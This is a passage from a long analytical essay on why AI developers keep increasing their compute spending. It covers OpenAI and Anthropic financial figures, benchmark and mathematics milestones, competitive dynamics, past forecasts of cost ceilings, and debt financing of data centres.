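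Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### How OpenAI divides its compute

Even before reasoning models became popular, OpenAI used little of its compute for final runs. Epoch AI worked from press reports of financial documents that OpenAI had shown investors. In 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and counted the full $2 billion, which brought the total to $6.8 billion.

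Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Together these runs cost about $500 million, or 7% of OpenAI's compute spending. Serving customers accounted for just over a quarter. The remaining two-thirds, about $4.5 billion, went to experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research.

The exact shares are uncertain because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024 and OpenAI has not explained how it separates training from research. The estimate for GPT-4.5 alone ranges from about $170 million to $790 million. But even if all the final runs had cost $1 billion in total, they would have taken only a fifth of research and development spending. The figure for serving customers also leaves out what Microsoft probably spent to run OpenAI's models in its own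 products. By 2025, the share spent on serving customers had risen to about half, while Anthropic still spent more on research.

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders what works. Denain and Wu checked this against the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but without its video models that share falls from 23% to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the data neither confirm nor refute the idea.

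### AI use by researchers

OpenAI's researchers have become heavy users of AI. The company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), report how much they use coding agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures for September. All amounts are at the list prices that outside customers pay.

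| Daily use per researcher, 2026 | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

At the October rate, the median researcher would use about $600,000 of AI in a year of 250 working days. Most of the total comes from the heaviest users, who consume much more than the median. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, the upper half would use at least $3.3 million a day, or a little over $800 million a year. OpenAI's actual cost is probably lower than the list price. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the agents probably still account for a small share of its compute spending.

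The agents do useful work, but their success varies by task. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for systems that serve models. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers would rather run fewer experiments than lose the agents.

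Agents also seem to increase the demand for experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its compute supply had also grown, so agents may not be the main cause.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its leading model, after finding early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models were already using about three times as many GPUs as Astra before the restrictions. OpenAI already had these chips, so the episode shows that researchers had other uses for them, but not that the company would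 have bought more.

### Which quantities paused

The compute in OpenAI's largest final training run stopped growing for about 18 months between GPT-4.5 and Astra. Across the industry, xAI's Grok 4 set a record with about twice GPT-4.5's compute, a month before GPT-5 was released, and Astra probably set another 14 months later. That gap is far shorter than the three years that would count as a plateau.

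The cost of the largest run has grown more slowly than before. Infobae's range for Astra's cost runs from about the estimated cost of Grok 4 to twice that. If the cost had grown 3.5-fold a year, it would have reached about $2.1 billion by Astra's release.

OpenAI kept increasing its development compute even after it found a way to train a better model with a smaller, cheaper final run. Epoch AI put the company's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year of GPT-5.

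Total compute grew even faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI plans to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025.

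## Who pays once the benchmarks are won

Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, AI systems beat several tests that people had cited as proof that machines still had far to go. If developers were paying for prestige, their spending should have slowed as fewer unbeaten tests remained. Enough is now known about the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic to check whether it did.

### Benchmark wins and compute bills

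| Date | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | OpenAI's o1 scored about 92%, which left little room to separate top models |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles | OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, above the contest's 85% target |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score |
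| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | An unreleased OpenAI model solved it |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude |

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives a few examples of a rule, which the solver must work out and apply. The benchmark's creators wanted to prevent solvers from relying on memorisation. The last two entries are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. The first concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the second, the Riemann Hypothesis, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checked the Riemann proof, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

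OpenAI won or shared four of these five victories, so its budget is the most direct test. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion in 2025, and testimony by OpenAI president Greg Brockman that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. The accounting differs somewhat between years, but not by enough to hide a cut.

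Anthropic's bill rose even faster. Epoch AI puts it at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times the 2023 quarterly average. The press reported totals and growth rates from Anthropic's share prospectus, which are enough to work out the quarters in between.

| Quarter | Compute ($ billions) | Revenue ($ billions) | Compute as a share of revenue |
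|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 251% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 177% |
| Q3 2025 (Olympiad) | 2.1 | about 1.4 | about 150% |
| Q4 2025 | 3.0 | about 2.0 | about 145% |
| Q1 2026 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 72% |
| Q2 2026 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 48% |
| Q3 2026 (Navier–Stokes) | 9.8 | 17.0 | 58% |

Spending did not fall after any of the wins. But developers order compute long before they use it, so a decision to spend less would take time to show in their accounts. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A developer that lost interest in December 2024 might therefore have gone on paying until mid-2026. Anthropic was spending four times as much in mid-2026 as a year earlier, so the wins of 2024 evidently did not discourage it. It is too early to tell for the two mathematical results of autumn 2026, because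 any reaction to them would show up between late 2027 and the spring of 2028.

A change in spending plans shows up in orders before it shows up in bills. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, and Tom's Hardware counts roughly $245 billion more in new minimums and leases since then. The company signed all of this after the Olympiad result.

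None of this shows why the companies spend. Compute bills and benchmark scores have both risen steadily, so they would look related even if they weren't. There is also no comparison group of developers that won no benchmarks. The dollar totals also include higher prices. Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that chips rented without a long contract cost over 40% more than in February 2026, and that Google was paying SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. That is about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the going rate.

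These figures are totals for whole companies, while the prestige argument is mainly about the largest training runs. OpenAI's largest run stopped growing for 18 months while its total spending rose sharply. A sceptic could accept every number above and still argue that the companies spent the new money on serving customers.

### Where Anthropic's compute goes

Anthropic's accounts are evidence against that reply. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus containing them, as companies must before selling shares to the American public. Until then, its finances had been known mostly through leaks.

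| $ billions | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3-fold |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9-fold |

The last two rows are estimates by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them, so the final row is the remainder after subtracting the cost of paying customers and the largest plausible cost of free users. The Financial Times arrived at a similar split, with about a quarter of capacity going to paying customers, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*.

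Anthropic's spending on development compute grew about twice as fast as its cost of serving customers, rising from roughly half of the bill in early 2025 to at least two-thirds a year later. Growth in the number of people using Claude therefore explains only part of the increase in Anthropic's spending.

The row does cover more than training. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and some of that code must go into products rather than new models. Training and serving are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes a source who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. A chip that the company rents to meet afternoon demand can train a model at night, and whether accountants count that as a training cost is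 partly a matter of convention.

### Customers' money and investors' money

The sponsor weighs prestige, revenue and knowledge against cost, and Anthropic's accounts provide figures for at least the revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving customers, marketing and fees to companies that resell Claude. This left about $10.8 billion, or 1.8 times the estimate for development compute. Other costs, such as staff, still left it with an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

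The timing makes the sum look worse than it is. Customers in early 2026 were paying for models that Anthropic had mostly trained in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates it spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute. The $5.9 billion went largely towards models that had yet to earn anything. A company that multiplies its research budget every year will tend to show a loss even if each model pays for itself. But a good average return does not prove that the last billion dollars was worth spending.

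Before that, the company relied on investors. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and had $4.6 billion of revenue. But it has spent little of the investors' money, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter on the prospectus. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had used about $9 billion of capital since its founding, while customers had brought in about $21 billion. Very roughly, customers have paid for two-thirds of Anthropic's spending to date.

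Some of these customers have other business ties to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that almost half of first-half revenue came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The same three companies rent computing power to Anthropic and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, also compete with it. When Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six make chips or rent out computing power. A supplier that invests in its customer has its own reasons to want the spending to continue, so the $26 billion is weaker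 evidence of outside demand than the $81.3 billion.

OpenAI relies far more on investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. Revenue did not even cover the $16 billion compute bill. For OpenAI, then, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that investors expect sales to catch up.

### How revenue turns into training compute

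*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI. AI companies spend some of the revenue on chips directly, and rising sales also lead investors to fund the next, larger order. Patel repeats an industry joke that the point of revenue from serving customers is to persuade investors to pay for bigger models. According to Epoch AI, lenders arranged much of the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres before the company's revenue rose sharply.

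How fast the loop can turn depends on how much revenue each dollar of compute brings in:

revenue per compute dollar = share of compute that serves customers × revenue per dollar of serving cost

For Anthropic, the figures for the first half of each year are

2025: 0.44 × $1.14 ≈ $0.50

2026: 0.27 × $6.84 ≈ $1.82

Revenue per compute dollar more than tripled even though a smaller share of compute spending went to serving customers, because each dollar spent running Claude for them earned six times as much as before. Better models probably explain part of this, since customers will pay more for them. Cheaper serving and scarcity also explain part of it. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its supply of compute, and a seller in that position has little need to cut prices.

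Patel argues that a developer that devotes most of its compute to serving customers is more or less admitting that progress has stalled, because it no longer considers training the better investment. Anthropic was shifting compute away from serving customers, while OpenAI had reached an even split between training and serving by 2025.

xAI's experience also fits the loop. The company trained Grok 4, the record-setting model of 2025, but its revenue was running below $1 billion a year as of late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, which had the paying customers. The rent is up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI notes is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. xAI was still planning a large expansion of Colossus 2.

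The weak point in the loop is that revenue need not go into training. Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo Ventures, which invested early in Anthropic, thinks today's models are good enough for the existing market. Inc. Russia reports his view that progress could slow by 20–30% without changing the economics, because developers can find new users, build AI into more products and give agents longer tasks. Menlo's stake in Anthropic was worth around $14 billion on paper, so Murphy has a financial reason to play down a slowdown. But if he is right, revenue could keep total compute growing for years while training levelled off.

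Anthropic takes the opposite view. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that, according to the company's draft prospectus, new models drive usage and revenue, and Anthropic needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Results from the third quarter of 2026 give this view some support. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% on the quarter before, a third of its previous growth rate, during what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch in the quality of its models relative to rivals'. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's competing coding tool, rose tenfold from early August. But customers had also begun to limit their spending and Anthropic was short of chips, so model quality doesn't explain all of the slowdown.

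### Rivalry

A developer may have to train a better model just to keep the customers it already has. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion. If their models are equally good they get $50 billion each, but if only one of them trains a better model, it takes $80 billion. Training costs $20 billion. One company's profit, in billions of dollars, is then

| | Rival does not train | Rival trains |
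|---|---|---|
| Company does not train | 50 | 20 |
| Company trains | 60 | 30 |

Each company earns more by training, whatever its rival does, so both train and end up with $30 billion each. If both stopped, they would have $50 billion each. In this invented example, the market never grows and there is no prize to win, yet both companies keep spending. The spending would end if the companies made a binding agreement, if one of them dropped out, or if customers stopped caring which model was slightly better.

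Anthropic's share of what American companies spend on AI rose to 40% while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, according to Quartz. OpenAI's executives called this a "wake-up call" and narrowed the company's focus to coding tools and business customers. When Anthropic limited usage at peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own usage limits. Compute has become a selling point, and in April 2026 OpenAI sent investors a memo about its lead in compute over Anthropic.

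Rivalry also explains why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could call for AI companies to slow down in September 2026, weeks before the company told investors it needed a steady stream of new models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out most of such a slowdown unless the whole industry takes part. A company in the table would behave this way if it preferred the top left corner but could not get there alone.

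Spending has limits even under competition. Axios reports that Amodei would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute and ruin Anthropic's margins. Spending heavily also doesn't guarantee a return. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions needed for a leading model, and judges that the money isn't bringing three of them success. If a few of the losers gave up, the winners would face less pressure to spend.

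### The hope of automating research

Some of the spending makes sense only if models will soon do much of the work of building their successors. Mowshowitz describes this as Anthropic's core business plan. The company calls it "closing the loop", and claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

The sponsor would count this as knowledge for the next model, which could be worth paying for even if customers were satisfied with what they had. A model slightly better at research might never sell well but could still shorten the work on the model after it. OpenAI's researchers are making the same bet by using agents heavily.

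A company that wants to raise $81 billion will describe its future favorably in its prospectus, but there is some outside evidence. METR's study found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as agreeing with many of METR's conclusions, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from AI and how much from having more chips and staff.

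This motive has the least to do with prestige, because most of the results stay inside the company. It is also the most speculative, and budgets that rest on it could shrink quickly if a few generations of models failed to speed up the work.

### What prestige still pays for

Developers still want fame. When they reach one target they choose another, and the targets have become more ambitious, from board games to school olympiads to major open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result looked like a race for prestige. OpenAI announced it on 8 September 2026, hours after Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released AI-assisted work on related equations. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, Buckmaster accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after hearing about the pair's research and copying their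 approach. OpenAI denied having had access to the work.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint declaration against this race. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, says it grew out of a week of discussion among the signatories, who judged the matter too urgent for wider consultation. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which takes time and depends on people working together. A company that treats a famous problem as a benchmark wants the answer rather than what mathematicians hope to learn by working on it. The signatories also saw a threat to other kinds of intellectual work.

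More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a critical reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who expects the declaration to age badly. Nguyen agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take many mathematicians, but Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

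The declaration is good evidence that developers still want prestige, but no evidence that prestige accounts for much of their spending. The Navier–Stokes effort took 88 hours and thousands of agents working in parallel. Even if those agents had occupied every chip OpenAI had, they would have used 1% of the company's annual compute, or about $500 million at the planned rate for 2026. The real figure was surely much lower.

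That leaves out the cost of training the model. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so the money spent training it was spent on Go. A model that can work on Navier–Stokes can presumably also write software, and its developer would have wanted it even without the publicity. If every famous problem were solved tomorrow, OpenAI could save the cost of attempting them but would still have reasons to train the next model.

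A defender of the prestige argument can say that fame is worth more than this because it attracts recruits, customers and above all investors. That is probably true, and it may matter a lot to a company that loses as much as OpenAI. In Anthropic's case, the timing counts against the argument. Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company already had the $81.3 billion. Anyone trying to raise the share price with the proof would have released it earlier. Fame that brings in capital also works like advertising, and companies don't usually stop advertising after one successful campaign.

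### Could revenue saturate too?

A benchmark saturates because no score can exceed 100%. Revenue has no fixed maximum, but it can't multiply forever. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. This calculation, from You and Bye, illustrates how unusual the growth is and is not a forecast.

So far there is little sign of a ceiling. By their figures, the two companies' combined revenue was running at $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. (Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own cut, so the sum is not quite consistent.)

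You and Bye separate two sources of this growth. One is progress, when models gain abilities that people will pay for. The other is diffusion, the spread of existing abilities to more users and uses, which slows after a few years as the market fills up. Each new ability may start its own wave of adoption. ChatGPT started one in 2022, and the coding agents of late 2025 started another. Total revenue is then the sum of many S-shaped curves, and it keeps rising steeply only if new ones keep starting.

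The total can be misleading. Suppose a new ability brings in $10 billion in its first year, $30 billion in its second and $40 billion in each year after that.

| Total revenue ($ billions) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stops after two new abilities | 10 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| One equally valuable ability every year | 10 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
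| Each year's ability worth twice the last | 10 | 50 | 140 | 320 | 680 |

In the first row, revenue doubles after the last advance. A developer looking at its sales in year 3 could easily conclude that its latest training run was paying off, when the growth came only from customers still adopting earlier advances. In the real market too, according to You and Bye, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving.

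Anthropic's prospectus does not show which source matters more. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The increase might come from progress, if Claude became able to take on larger jobs, or equally from diffusion inside each company, if its use spread from a trial in one department to the whole company. The same two explanations could account for the rise in the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year, from about 950 to 11,900 over the same period.

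Some large customers have already capped their spending on AI. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee per month, and that Walmart introduced similar caps. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said Microsoft aimed eventually to pay it nothing. Such decisions matter because two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and about 80% of revenue depended on usage, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Customers who pay by usage can cut back within weeks. Still, if growth continued at the disappointing third quarter's pace, it would be more than fourfold over a year.

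If revenue did level off, spending on training might not follow for some time. Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure had reached about $895 billion by November 2026. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic owes most of the money whether or not it uses the chips. The main exception is the SpaceX contract, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Many of the other contracts run until 2033 or later.

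If sales slumped, Anthropic would therefore still have to pay for chips that its customers did not need, and the obvious use for them would be training. Training runs could even grow for a year or two as a result. Anthropic would make cuts when it decided what to order next.

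## Limits that could stop the growth anyway

Training compute could stop growing even if developers never lost interest in winning benchmarks. New text to train on may run short, and training runs are nearing the point where making them longer no longer helps. Developers could also run out of money, wait years for each larger data centre, use up the world's supply of chips, or decide to hold back on scaling. Most of these limits would slow growth without ending it.

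### Carey's budget ceiling

In July 2018, Carey calculated how long the largest experiments could keep getting more expensive. Compute was growing tenfold in a little under a year, while the price of computation had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero,

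years until the ceiling = log10(ceiling ÷ $10 million) × years per tenfold rise

Carey set a company's spending ceiling at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on all their research and development in a year. He set a state's at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, about the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

| Sponsor | Ceiling | Tenfold rises needed | Years from July 2018 | Date reached |
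|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $20 billion | 3.3 | 3.7–4.6 | Spring 2022 to early 2023 |
| US government | $200 billion | 4.3 | 4.9–6.0 | Spring 2023 to summer 2024 |

If specialised chips made computation 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last another three to four years, which is how Carey got an outer limit of ten years.

Carey's formula uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold rises in compute per year, but 0.97 is the number of years compute took to grow tenfold. Correcting this small error gives a tenfold rise in cost every 1.05 to 1.28 years, which brings the dates forward by three to six months.

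Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended for reasons unrelated to the ceilings. Continuing the trend to May 2020 would have required a training run costing $200 million to $400 million. GPT-3, which OpenAI published that month, cost about $5 million. When the trend broke, the largest runs cost less than a thousandth of what Carey thought a company could afford. Carey had warned that the ceilings were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner.

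### Lohn and Musser's forecast

In a 2022 analysis for CSET, Lohn and Musser extended the same trend and estimated its cost at Google's public rates. On that trend, a training run at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. They then compared the projected costs for later years with those of famous public projects.

| Date | Cost of the largest run, if the trend continued |
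|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, as much as finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion, as much as a year of the Apollo programme at the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | The whole of US GDP |

Cheaper computation would delay the limits only slightly. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the last date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Errors in the ceilings make little difference either. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP and Carey put it at about 0.5%, but at this rate of growth a fourfold difference in the ceiling moves the date by only seven months.

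Lohn and Musser also estimated when the trend would use up the world's chips. They guessed that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year and kept each for three years. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need all 105 million of those chips for three years. At the speed they assumed, the chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second. Epoch AI's count of the chips sold by the end of 2025 implies roughly 7 × 10^21 at 35% utilisation, so Lohn and Musser's guess was within a factor of three of that figure.

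Their main prediction, that the trend would break within two to three years, was correct, and they suspected that it already had. Grok 4, which held the record for training compute in July 2025, used about a 900th of what it would have used if the trend had continued. They also wrote that growth would probably "slow rather than end abruptly", and it slowed from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold.

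They were less accurate about what would come next. They expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and narrower applications than on larger runs, but Grok 4 used over 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. They also thought data traffic between chips might be the main obstacle to larger runs. Microsoft and Nvidia had used 4,480 chips to train Megatron-Turing NLG, with each copy of the model spread over 280. Some experts doubted that developers could go much further, but OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips.

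### Where the ceiling is now

Carey's calculation still works with newer numbers. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million. If the cost of the largest run triples each year, it will reach $20 billion in late 2028 and $200 billion around the start of 2031. If it grows 3.5-fold each year, it will reach those amounts in mid-2028 and spring 2030. Astra's estimated cost suggests that growth has recently been slower than either rate, which would make both dates later.

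The amount a company could spend on a training run has also risen. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a $20 billion run no longer looks impossible for a company, although it would leave much less for everything else.

The purchase price of a cluster is a tighter limit than the cost of a training run, because someone has to pay for the whole cluster first. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates the full cost of successive training systems, including buildings and networks. The 100,000-chip clusters of 2024 cost $4–5 billion each. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips, would cost $22–28 billion. If costs keep growing at that pace, a system in 2028 would cost $140 billion, which the post describes as barely plausible. One in 2030 would cost $770 billion, and the post predicts that nobody will fund it unless AI has become far more valuable by then.

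Training compute would keep growing even if budgets stopped growing at that point, because chips would continue to improve. The post estimates that the computing power of the largest training system has been growing 3.55-fold a year. With a fixed budget, it would grow about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase that the post projects for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

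A commenter expected a milder slowdown, estimating growth of about 1.56-fold a year by multiplying growth in chip production by improvements in the chips. The commenter also expected chip designers to cut their large profit margins if demand weakened. The post's author replied that they could do this only once. Removing the avoidable margin entirely might cut the cost of a training system by 60%, which is worth less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

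### How suppliers help Anthropic borrow

Developers can spend more than they earn if lenders believe the revenue will come. In November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan.

About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, borrows the money from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors, who have a claim on the equipment if the payments stop.

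Broadcom, a chip company that benefits when customers install more TPUs, guarantees some of the debt, which is split into three parts. Lenders know less about how Anthropic would cope with a bad year than how Broadcom would, so the guarantee lowers the borrower's interest costs.

| Part | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
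| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the equipment company owed the full amount, and the equipment then sold for $18 billion. The A1 and A2 investors would receive all of that, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $12 billion, and the B investors would get nothing. Broadcom's obligation is reportedly capped at $29 billion. Broadcom can also take over the lease instead of having the equipment sold.

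The B investors accepted this risk in return for 2.75 percentage points a year more than A2 pays. On $24 billion, that gap comes to $660 million a year. The guarantee saves at most that much on A2, because part of the gap reflects the order of repayment.

A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Project companies at five sites have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, lenders still charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI thinks partly reflects the risk of construction delays.

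Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the first limit to stop growth. Broadcom and its partners describe the TPU deal as the start of a programme to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for several developers by 2028. At roughly the first deal's price per gigawatt, that would cost about $700 billion. Broadcom and Google are far richer than Anthropic was when it made these plans, but they can't guarantee unlimited sums, and lenders will value a supplier's new guarantees less if it has already made many.

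### The Bank of England's warning

In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that this kind of financing was making the whole financial system more fragile. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

Google's rent guarantees are an example of circular financing, because they cover buildings that will house Google's own chips. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, Google could lose a customer and have to pay that customer's landlords at the same time. Lenders might then charge every similar project more.

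The Bank was concerned about the size of the commitments as well as their structure. It expected the hyperscalers, the technology companies with the largest data-centre businesses, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The hyperscalers' total potential exposure was slightly over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, so the companies would have to pay much of it only in some circumstances.

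The Bank thought these arrangements might come under strain if investors merely lowered their forecasts of AI revenue, as Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports. Some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, were already becoming choosier about data-centre deals. But the Bank also expected the industry's financing needs to rise again in 2027, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, and recent falls in share prices had so far had little effect on other markets.

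The Bank did not predict that lending would stop. If lending did stop, the deals already signed would keep adding chips for a while. AI XPV Platform, for example, draws its loans in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and expects to have drawn around $24 billion by summer 2027. A credit crisis would reduce new orders first, while total computing power would keep growing until the last chips on order were delivered. Training runs could grow for longer if developers gave them a larger share of their chips.

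### Longer waits for larger clusters

Money also takes time to turn into computing power. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait at each level of investment.

| Main task | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
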